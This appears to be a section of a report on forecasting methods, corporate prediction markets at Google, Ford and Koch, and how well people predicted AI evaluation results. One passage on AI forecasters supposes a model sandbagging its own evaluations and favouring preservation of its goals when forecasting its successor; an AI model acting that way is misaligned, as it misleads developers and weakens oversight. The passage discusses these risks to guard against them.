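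Atanasov and colleagues chose their exponents using results from earlier seasons of the tournament, which had 346 resolved questions in all. They arrived at 1.5 for ordinary forecasters and 1.32 for teams of proven ones. Their full formula also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, so that the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one. A company with a dozen resolved questions can't estimate such numbers reliably, but it would lose little accuracy by using a simpler formula. Among the best forecasters, the full formula scored 0.156 and a plain average scored 0.166, a much smaller difference than the one between these forecasters and everyone else.

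### Repeated anonymous rounds

The Delphi method lets people learn from each other before anyone combines their answers. A coordinator asks each person for a probability and their reasons, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. People revise their estimates in private, and the coordinator repeats the process until the estimates are close together or a set number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with the head of research.

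In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) stopped asking for new estimates when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The engineers' estimates of 10, 20 and 40 per cent have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so under this rule the engineers would answer again. Suppose the one who said 40 had assumed the model would have internet access during the test, and learns from the summary that it won't. The second answers might be 12, 18 and 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The coordinator can then stop and combine them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 18 per cent.

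This figure shouldn't be extremised much, if at all, because the engineers have already shared their evidence. Agreement doesn't prove the figure is accurate, since people may move towards the middle because they dislike standing out, even when their answers are anonymous. Keeping the first-round answers lets a company check later whether discussion improved them.

Barrett and colleagues also gave more weight to participants whose estimates changed little between rounds, because they considered consistent answers more credible. This would be a mistake for a staff panel, because an engineer who corrected a wrong assumption after the first round would count for less than a colleague who never reconsidered.

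### Markets compared with polls

Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran the first large experimental comparison of the two methods, as part of the same tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls in which teams discussed the questions beat the market once the researchers weighted recent forecasts and good forecasters more heavily and corrected for excessive caution. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a developer preparing safeguards would need the forecast.

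This comparison put polls against markets without a market maker. The 2024 study used Hanson's rule instead and also separated proven forecasters from the rest. The "elite" groups consisted of people who had finished in the top 2 per cent of their group in an earlier season, often called superforecasters. All four groups forecast 136 questions:

| Method | Forecasters | Number of people | Average Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
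|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Ordinary | 404 | 0.215 |
| Team poll | Ordinary | 430 | 0.203 |
| Market | Elite | 122 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | Elite | 139 | 0.156 |

The polls scored slightly better in both cases, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The elite groups' advantage of about 21 per cent is much clearer. It came from being better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The ordinary groups' probabilities were at least as well calibrated.

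The comparison between the two elite groups is less certain because most of the experienced elite forecasters chose their own method, and most of those who chose picked polls. Some of the polls' small advantage also came from extremising. When the researchers applied the 1.32 exponent to the elite market's prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

Atanasov and colleagues also cite a study of the US intelligence community's own prediction market, where professional analysts had access to classified information. Elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than the analysts. The two groups differed in who was forecasting as well as in how, so the result doesn't show that polls are better than markets. It does suggest that privileged information can't always make up for a lack of forecasting skill. That gives a company reason to keep scoring the forecasts of the people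 closest to a model rather than assume they know best.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked people in a prediction market to state a probability whenever they wanted to trade. Combining these probabilities with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone. A company that already has a market could get much of the benefit of a poll by adding one question to its trading page.

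For a group of 20 staff, a poll with team discussion or Delphi rounds is better than a market. It works with a handful of people, and the reasons they give help whoever has to make the decision. Traders in a market have an incentive to keep their reasons to themselves until they have bought what they want. Polls also make it easier to protect sensitive information, because the coordinator doesn't have to show everyone the combined forecast. A group of 200 could use either method, but if it chooses a market, it should use a market maker. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) advised a lending company against most internal markets, partly because maintaining them and writing good questions takes work.

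The gains from choosing elite forecasters will be harder to reproduce. The tournament drew on 1,000 to 3,000 people a season, while the top 2 per cent of 200 staff is four people. Atanasov and colleagues suggest at least five to ten forecasters per question, so a company that size would have to select less strictly and would probably gain less. The number of forecasters matters less than their quality. A plain average of forecasts from only two elite teams, 24 to 28 people in all, scored 0.176, well ahead of the 0.203 that the ordinary poll scored with its full formula.

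A poll may also help a company find its better forecasters sooner. Among ordinary participants who stayed for two seasons in a row, the correlation between their rankings in the first and second seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one lucky bet can greatly improve someone's ranking. But the top traders did no worse than the top poll forecasters when they later took part in the same poll.

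Good forecasts took a lot of time. The average elite forecaster answered more than 70 per cent of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, or at least 475 forecasts in nine months. At five minutes each, that would take about 40 hours. The questions concerned geopolitics, economics and public health, and had answers that anyone could check. No one in these studies was forecasting their own employer's tests, and the researchers say that rare events and long-term trends need separate study.

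### AI systems as forecasters

Barrett and colleagues replaced the people in a Delphi panel with an AI model. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities for 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and each copy saw a summary of the others' answers between rounds. All the questions opened after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have learned the answers.

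The researchers report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community on these questions, even though the community's final forecasts could draw on months of later news. The panel's probabilities were also less extreme. But calibration is only part of accuracy, and 100 questions is a small sample. The copies tended to be wrong on the questions where they disagreed most, although this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it holds up, a company could treat disagreement among the copies as a reason to ask people instead.

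Fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and will often share the same mistakes, even if the prompt gives them different expert roles. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence and no reason to extremise the combined forecast, meaning to move it closer to 0 or 1. A panel of several different models would be more informative.

GPT-4o-mini is old by now, and AI forecasting has improved steadily on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. The benchmark's developers projected that AI systems could catch up with the best human forecasters in about a year if the trend continued. But the benchmark covers public questions, so it doesn't show how well an AI system would forecast the result of an unpublished test, where the most relevant evidence is in a company's internal documents.

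The main attraction of using an AI system is that it saves labor. If all 50 copies had gone through five rounds on all 100 questions, they would have produced 25,000 estimates. At ten minutes per estimate, people would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A company could ask an AI system about every test in its safety framework, repeat the questions whenever new results came in, and vary the assumptions, for instance by asking about the autonomy test with one, three or six months of extra elicitation. Asking so many questions would also build up a record of accuracy much faster than a staff panel could.

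Developers are most tempted by the savings when they can use their newest model to forecast its own evaluation results. If the model sandbags, deliberately performing worse in tests than in real use, a problem OpenAI studies, then a low forecast would match a low score and both would understate the model's ability. Even without deception, a model that has learned little about a new prompting technique may underestimate how much the technique would raise its score, and human forecasters who consulted the model would repeat the error.

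A model's forecasts about its successor raise a different concern, because the successor's release may depend on them. The model might favour its developer's plans as a result of its training, or favour whatever would preserve its own goals, though no one has observed either in forecasting. The company has a more obvious interest in the result, and it picks the model, writes the prompt and decides which documents to include. Barrett and colleagues deliberately used a setting that makes answers vary, so a team that wanted a low number could run the panel several times and report the lowest result.

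Some of this is easy to prevent. The company can set the prompt, the documents and the number of runs before it sees any forecast, and keep all the results. It can score an AI system's forecasts about itself separately from its forecasts about other models, to see whether they err in one direction. It can also use another developer's model as the forecaster. Most companies would not send confidential test results to a competitor, but they could run an openly available model on their own computers.

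## What company prediction markets got right and why most closed

Staff at Google, Ford and dozens of other companies have used internal markets to forecast their employers' sales, deadlines and products. In the cases researchers could check, the markets were usually more accurate than the companies' existing forecasts. Most of the markets closed, though rarely because of poor accuracy.

### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch

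The largest body of evidence comes from Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate, whose markets Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). A longer working version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes the data in detail and identifies the conglomerate, called Firm X in the 2015 paper, as Koch Industries. Cowgill helped create Google's market when he worked there and later received financial support from the company, so he had reasons to want the market to look good, but he and Zitzewitz still found many faults in it.

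| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 invited staff |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Reduction in squared error compared with in-house experts | 27% | 26% | 8 to 9% |

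Google's market covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly objectives, such as finishing a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Ford's staff forecast weekly sales and how focus groups would react to possible new features. Koch's staff forecast events outside the company, such as unemployment figures, commodity prices and elections.

Ford provides the most demanding comparison, because it already employed experts to forecast weekly sales and planned its parts and production around their figures. The researchers compared each expert forecast, issued 11 days before the sales week began, with the market price just before it came out. The market's squared errors were on average 26 per cent smaller than the experts'. However, there were only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally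 good.

Google and Koch had no official forecasts of this kind. When Google's organisers wrote a question about Gmail users, for example, they asked the product manager to divide the possible answers into five equally likely ranges. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated the middle of those ranges as the manager's forecast and compared it with prices from the first day of trading. A manager who is only setting sensible ranges may not try as hard as someone whose forecast determines how many trucks to build. Google's market was therefore compared with a weaker benchmark than Ford's was, although its advantage is much less likely to be due to chance.

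The gains also look bigger when measured in squared error than in the size of a typical miss. If Ford's expert typically missed weekly sales by 1,000 vehicles, a 26 per cent cut in squared error would reduce the typical miss to about 860. At Koch, the typical miss shrank by only 4 or 5 per cent.

The best combination of the two forecasts of Ford's sales gave the market's a weight of 0.67 and the expert's 0.38, so the expert knew something that the price did not reflect. An AI company with a skilled evaluation team would probably do better to combine the team's forecasts with those of other staff than to choose between them. At Google, though, the managers' ranges added nothing useful once the market price was known.

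Earlier trials at other companies were mostly much smaller. Yagudin and colleagues describe two that used real money and had only 20 to 60 traders each. At Hewlett-Packard, the market forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's own process. At Siemens, traders were sure a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still showed it could finish on time. The market was more accurate. The largest of the early trials, a sales market at Intel, covered 46 combinations of product and period.

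The Siemens result suggests that a market could help an AI developer predict whether a safeguard will be ready when a new model is. Engineers often know that a project is late before the official schedule shows it, and a market gives them a way to say so without confronting a manager.

### Optimism, moods and neighbours

Traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about the company. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, examined the 157 questions on which one answer was clearly better for Google than another. On average, traders overpriced the better outcomes by about 10 percentage points. The bias was much worse on questions with only two possible answers, where the good outcome traded at an average of 46 cents but happened only about 20 per cent of the time.

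The optimistic bias appeared only in markets on things Google's employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time, how good a product would be or whether an office would open. Markets on demand for Google's products and on outside news did not show it. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz later divided the questions more finely, they found the strongest optimism in those about deadlines.

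A run of bad luck at Google probably doesn't explain this pattern. The company's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when optimism in the prediction market was greatest.

Daily changes in the share price also affected the forecasts. Cowgill and colleagues found that after Google's stock rose by 2 per cent in a day, a fairly ordinary gain, the overpricing of good outcomes grew by about 4.4 percentage points. The effect was gone a day later. If real news about the company's projects had raised the stock, the forecasts should have stayed higher, so a temporary change in mood is the more likely explanation. Many employees also owned stock or options, however, so mood may not fully explain the effect.

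An AI company could easily guard against such swings by collecting forecasts over several days instead of on a single afternoon. If the company has no daily share price, a successful launch or a large funding round might affect its staff similarly, though no one has tested this.

New employees at Google were more optimistic than their colleagues, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, and they may have mistaken the company's targets for predictions. Google advised teams to set objectives they would meet about 65 per cent of the time, so anyone who bet on all of them succeeding would have lost money.

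People working on a project and their friends were also more likely to bet on its success. Together they made about 10 per cent of trades. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less reason to defend a particular project, tended to bet against them and earned better returns.

We can't easily tell how much of this optimism was sincere. Staff who wanted to impress their managers would have had the most reason to inflate prices on their own deadlines, where the bias was largest. But that motive doesn't explain why the bias was larger on days when the stock went up. The bias had also almost disappeared by the end of the two and a half years, when staff presumably wanted to impress their managers as much as ever. Experience seems to have corrected much of it. More experienced traders bet against the optimists, and traders who had done badly were less likely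 to come back the next quarter.

Ford's market in new features had no time to improve in this way. Staff predicted whether focus groups would show enough interest in a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, at a given price. Contracts trading below about 70 cents were usually priced much too high, and features that divided the staff never won over the focus groups. After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus groups' verdict. Traders then had to guess what their colleagues would think, and the researchers could no longer check the market's accuracy.

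Of all the forecasts at the three companies, these were the most like forecasting a dangerous-capability evaluation, because staff were predicting the result of a test of their own product, and they were also the ones where staff did worst. Ford still found the prices useful. It said in 2011 that it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a branded bicycle carrier because of how the features traded.

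Koch's prices showed almost no bias. Its staff were forecasting events they had no control over, which would help reduce bias, but on average they also traded far more often than staff at Google or Ford. The study cannot separate the effect of forecasting such events from the effect of practice.

Google's data also show how far opinions spread around an office. Cowgill and colleagues knew where each trader sat, to within a few feet. If a colleague ten feet away had already bet on an outcome, an employee who traded was 12 to 20 per cent more likely to take the same side. The effect weakened with distance along the same floor, and people on different floors agreed no more than people in different cities.

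Sitting together seems to have made Google traders' opinions more alike. The researchers could test whether Google had instead seated like-minded people together, because its American employees changed desks about every 90 days. Traders' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of the people they had sat beside three months earlier, but not those of the people they would sit beside three months later.

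How an AI company should combine its staff's forecasts depends partly on how independent those forecasts are. If ten members of an evaluation team share a room and all say 20 per cent, they may have only two or three separate opinions. The company would then have little reason to extremise their average by moving it further from 50 per cent. Asking a few people from other floors or offices might add more information than asking another ten from the same room.

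### Google's two markets

Google opened its first market, Prophit, in April 2005. Employees built it during the 20% of their work time that the company then let them spend on their own ideas. The company's internal home page showed the prices, and over the next three years about a fifth of the workforce placed a bet.

The market influenced at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders expected it to fail again. At a company-wide meeting, another executive joked about how little employees flattered management. Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

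The market may have prompted this, or managers may have been about to act after six failures anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets help by choosing at random which of Google's objectives would have them, then comparing the two groups' success rates. They calculated that Google had too few suitable objectives for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. Google's was the largest company market of its time, so companies with smaller ones are unlikely to be able to tell whether their markets improve decisions.

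Prophit closed for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. According to Schwarz, its creators had always meant to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law prevented this. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, to permit public prediction markets, but by 2010 the financial crisis had ended most politicians' interest in loosening financial rules. Google's support for the project faded, most of the team left, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. In 2012, Cowgill wrote to his former colleagues that they should have treated the internal market "as a product in its own right".

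Schwarz took that advice when he launched a second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. Employees had just gone home because of the pandemic and wanted to know when offices would reopen. Several times, the market put a high probability on a new pandemic policy well before Google announced it. By late 2022, about 15,000 people had placed a bet, ten times as many as had used Prophit.

Managers were harder to win over. Schwarz ran trials for one division after another, and most managers were supportive, but few would commit any staff or money. Google's data-centre planners had good reason to want better forecasts, since an error could waste hundreds of millions of dollars or leave important products short of computing power. Most of them accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate. But hundreds of people used those forecasts, and the planners' managers judged the planners on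 whether their process was transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. The process also determined which parts of Google got scarce computing capacity, and a market could have disrupted that allocation.

Gleangen eventually became part of Google's behavioural economics team, which in August 2024 was still working to make it useful to senior management. By then it had lasted longer than most company markets, but that doesn't show that executives relied on it.

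Before Gleangen, Schwarz had tried to start a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent. Waymo measured safety with data from real driving, simulations and statistical models, but its divisions defined the measures differently and had access to different data. Schwarz was developing a measure of the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre, and the engineers he spoke to disagreed widely about which projects would improve it. This disagreement mattered because Waymo's leaders chose between projects partly on each project's expected effect on safety.

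Schwarz built a prototype in which engineers forecast the safety measures, and showed the results to every senior manager who would see him. One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate the measures across the company, but that this was contrary to his division's goal of restricting such information. Schwarz found no other support among management, and within a year of joining the company he moved back to Google.

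Of the company markets on record, this one is the closest to an AI developer's safety decisions. The questions concerned a safety measure, the engineers had relevant knowledge, and the forecasts could have helped management decide where to put its effort. The vice-president's objection was not about the quality of the forecasts, and he may have had a good reason for it. Waymo had recently sued Uber over trade secrets that it accused a former engineer of taking, and had become more careful about who could see internal information. An AI developer has similar reasons to keep test results within a small group, since the details could help rivals or attackers.

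In 2022, Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language model teams launched a forecasting contest with prizes. Some questions covered technical milestones, such as how many parameters (adjustable numbers) Google's next model would have. Others covered products, such as whether Google would put a language model into Gmail by the following spring. When OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, Google's executives scrambled to respond. Most employees who worked on language models, or had used Google's own, were much less surprised.

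The contest had the right forecasters but didn't ask them what executives would have wanted to know, such as when Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook and how large OpenAI's next model would be. Schwarz concluded that forecasts about competitors are also easier to use, because no one inside the company has to defend a failing project when the market price falls.

A company's staff may predict rivals' plans little better than outsiders can, because their only private information about those plans comes from friends and former colleagues. Yagudin and colleagues recommend public forecasting sites for questions that need little inside knowledge, and in 2021 they estimated that a tournament on one such site would cost $1,000 to $5,000. An AI company's researchers are better placed than most companies' staff to forecast rivals, because they know how hard a given advance is and how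 soon another laboratory could achieve it. Anthropic has committed to delays that depend on how close its competitors are, so such forecasts would feed directly into a safety decision.

### Why companies stopped

When Google's market produced an embarrassing forecast, executives laughed and then acted on it. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market closed or restricted after it predicted trouble with a project. They think most readers would have heard of one of those projects because it failed so publicly.

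Companies may have closed their prediction markets for several reasons. A manager whose project is in trouble may not want anyone to measure its chances before the results are in. If management already knows about the problem, the market may mainly spread the bad news among staff and damage morale. A market that reveals the likely failure of an important project also creates inside information, which a listed company may have to disclose to shareholders or keep its employees from trading on. Google avoided this by not running markets on the objectives most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

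Yagudin and colleagues from the forecasting group Samotsvety considered many more explanations in 2021. They were much surer that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than of the reasons. Most of the markets they found lasted only a short time. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when its academic partners finished their research.

Cost may be one reason most of these markets closed. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the company pays between $1,000 and $40,000 for the answer. Yagudin and colleagues roughly estimated that the time Google's staff spent on Prophit was worth $1.5 million, though they thought it could have been as little as $50,000 or as much as $15 million. A forecast is worth this cost only if it changes a decision. Sales forecasts often don't, because salespeople will try to sell as much as they can regardless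 of the forecast.

The benefits are also hard to notice. If a market made a company's decisions 20 per cent better, managers might not see the difference among everything else that affects their results, and would drop the market after a trial. Yagudin and colleagues add that if internal markets were extremely useful, the news would have spread as people changed jobs. This is a reasonable argument against a large and obvious benefit, but a weaker one against a modest benefit or one that managers would prefer not to have.

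Hanson argues that markets remove excuses. A manager who misses a deadline can normally say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but not if a contract paying $1 for meeting the deadline had traded at 15 cents for two months. People who appoint a colleague or choose a project may also have aims they don't admit to, such as strengthening their own faction, and a market on which choice is best for the company would expose those aims.

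In a 2026 online discussion, the founder of Inkling Markets, which supplied the software for the Ford and Koch markets, gave an account that supports the political explanation. The founder's two companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks over 20 years. According to the founder, clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. The second problem made the first worse, since staff saw little point in making forecasts that leaders would ignore. Leaders who ignored accurate forecasts often did so because using them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

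A supplier has an interest in blaming its customers, and clients may not give their real reasons when they cancel a contract. Few clients would have measured accuracy as carefully as Cowgill and Zitzewitz did, so they may not have known how good the forecasts were. Still, the supplier's account fits the data-centre planners, who believed the market was accurate but had no use for it. It also fits the four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble.

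### The dispute over funding

Charities and donors have spent heavily on forecasting, much of it about AI, in the hope of better decisions. A successful forecaster on the prediction market Manifold argued against this spending in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). The post puts the total from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money, at nearly $100 million. The forecaster could find no case in which forecasts had demonstrably improved a decision that mattered, while other charities funded by the movement could count the lives they had saved or the hens they had freed from cages. The forecaster believes the work continues because people in the movement enjoy it and feel productive doing it.

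The fullest reply, *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026), came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars of this money. The chief executive says the institute's work has informed decisions about AI companies' safety frameworks, mostly by estimating biological and cyber risks and how far particular safeguards would reduce them. If so, structured forecasting already influences the kind of decision an internal market would inform. But most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the companies would have done without the forecasts. One reader objected that influencing these policies is no achievement if the policies are poor or the companies ignore them.

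Outsiders can partly check one example in the reply. Participants in a tournament run by the institute predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement, and the institute says it was told that the forecasts had helped prompt the idea. The tournament seems to have changed what a funder paid for, but this doesn't show whether the resulting benchmarks have improved any safety decision.

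The chief executive concedes much to the critics, including that the research has had far less impact than hoped and that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress. The reply also argues that we can expect more impact in future because AI systems may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Lower costs would not solve the problem of managers who don't want to know the answer.

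A better answer to the original post may be that donors paid for the wrong things. The director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy that works with governments and AI companies, makes this case in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026). Funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research reports that few officials read, while people who wanted to train civil servants struggled to get funding. The British government and a US intelligence agency ended their internal markets. In the director's experience, officials often need help working out which questions to ask, and do not care whether a forecast is 2 per cent more accurate.

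The director thinks numerical forecasts are useful mainly because they reveal disagreements. Two members of a safety committee might agree that a model is "unlikely" to help a novice build a weapon. If one means 5 per cent and the other 45, they need to find out why before they approve its release. A company can get this benefit from a short poll of the committee, without building a market or recruiting hundreds of traders. The director sells this kind of help and so has a financial interest in the argument, but a company could try the poll in an hour's meeting at its next release.

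The dispute is mainly about charitable money, and polling its own staff would cost an AI company much less. But the critics' central objection still applies, because there is still no controlled evidence that companies that use forecasts make better decisions than those that don't.

### What applies to safety questions

The evidence on accuracy applies best to questions like those these companies asked. Questions about next month's test score or the launch date of a misuse filter will resolve soon, and staff can learn from the results. But Google's staff were most optimistic about launch dates, so a company shouldn't be reassured if a new market gives a safeguard a 46 per cent chance of being ready on time. The company can keep a separate record of its deadline forecasts to see whether they are also too optimistic, but it can't simply subtract Google's error from its own prices.

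The effect of optimism on forecasts of test results is less clear. More Gmail users were good for Google, but a high score on a hacking test has mixed implications. It shows that the model is capable, which researchers may be proud of, but it may also delay the release. The engineers who trained the model might therefore overestimate its score while the product team underestimates it. Recording each forecaster's team would show whether this happens. The possibility of such bias is also a reason to include forecasters from outside both teams.

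AI developers will find it harder to give their forecasters practice. Google's market ran roughly 25 to 30 questions a quarter, and its traders took more than two years to lose their optimistic bias. A developer that asks only whether each new model will cross a capability threshold would have a handful of answers in that time. Its forecasters could learn faster if it asked about the individual tests in every evaluation, including routine ones whose results don't affect any decision.

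None of this helps much in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Koch's staff answered 1,345 questions in almost five years, more than most companies could manage. If every question had been about an event with a true probability of 0.1 per cent, only one or two would have happened. Good calibration on unemployment figures and oil prices is no evidence that the same people can judge such rare events.

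AI developers would face almost the same secrecy problem. Google left some of its most important objectives out of its markets because too few people could know about them, and an AI developer's most dangerous test results are even more sensitive. Koch's experience suggests that a restricted group can work if its members take part often, as 57 of the 58 people invited did without prize money. An AI company could invite a similar number of staff who already have access to the results.

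AI developers do have one advantage over Google, whose managers could easily ignore the market because they weren't expected to check it at any fixed point. A developer with a safety framework already requires a committee or a named officer to review the evidence before a release, and could add a forecast to the documents they receive. That would ensure the decision-makers received the forecast, though executives at the four companies that closed or restricted their markets had seen the forecasts too.

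## How well people predict AI test results

Staff at Google, Ford and Koch mostly forecast deadlines, sales and economic figures. There seems to be no public, scored record of an AI company's staff predicting the results of its own dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest evidence comes from outsiders who predicted how AI models would do on other tests and from two trials that measured how much the models help people.

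### Early forecasts of test scores

In 2021, forecasters predicted how well the best AI model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve 12.7 per cent, and many considered anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Models improved much faster than expected. Forecasts for 2023 were also too low, and AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

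The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
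|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

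If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models raise scores on many tests at once, so this was probably closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The participants were cautious about some new technology but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

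Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Still, a company can draw a trend line through its last few models' scores in minutes, and it should rely on its forecasters only if they are more accurate than that line.

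### The virology test

In 2025, the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study much more relevant to a developer's safety decisions. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI models would reach various capabilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030.

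The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with five teams of virologists. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

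A developer that had planned its safeguards around the median date would have been at least five years late. The respondents may have misjudged the current models as much as future progress, since nobody had yet compared those models' abilities with the virologists'. They also had to guess how well the human teams would do. A company could remove some of this uncertainty by testing its current model and a group of experts before asking anyone to forecast the next model's score.

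The experts also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the top virology team in a test in early 2026. These figures limit how likely a consistent forecaster could have thought that result was. If p is its probability, then:

p × 1.5 per cent ≤ 0.3 per cent

So p can't be more than 20 per cent. This rule doesn't have to hold for group medians, but the limit is consistent with the late dates that most respondents gave.

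In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

For its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would first achieve high scores on its tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. The later dates are still in the future, so these forecasts can't yet provide much evidence of how accurately people predict test results. They do show that a developer can have outsiders forecast its evaluations and that it needs a separate forecast for each capability.

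### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel on AI every month. It recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score an AI model would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

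That jump looks less dramatic when counted in problems. One reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier, the four leading models had each solved one, though together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a model that solved two would have come close to the 14 per cent forecast. The experts' forecast was still too low, but such a small test can make progress look more sudden than it is.

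The panel next predicted results from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best model's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours, panellists predicted the longest horizon at that rate by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

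On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. Their medians would be right only if progress almost stopped.

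Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Her forecast already allowed for faster progress than the trend since 2019, which pointed to a little under 20 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

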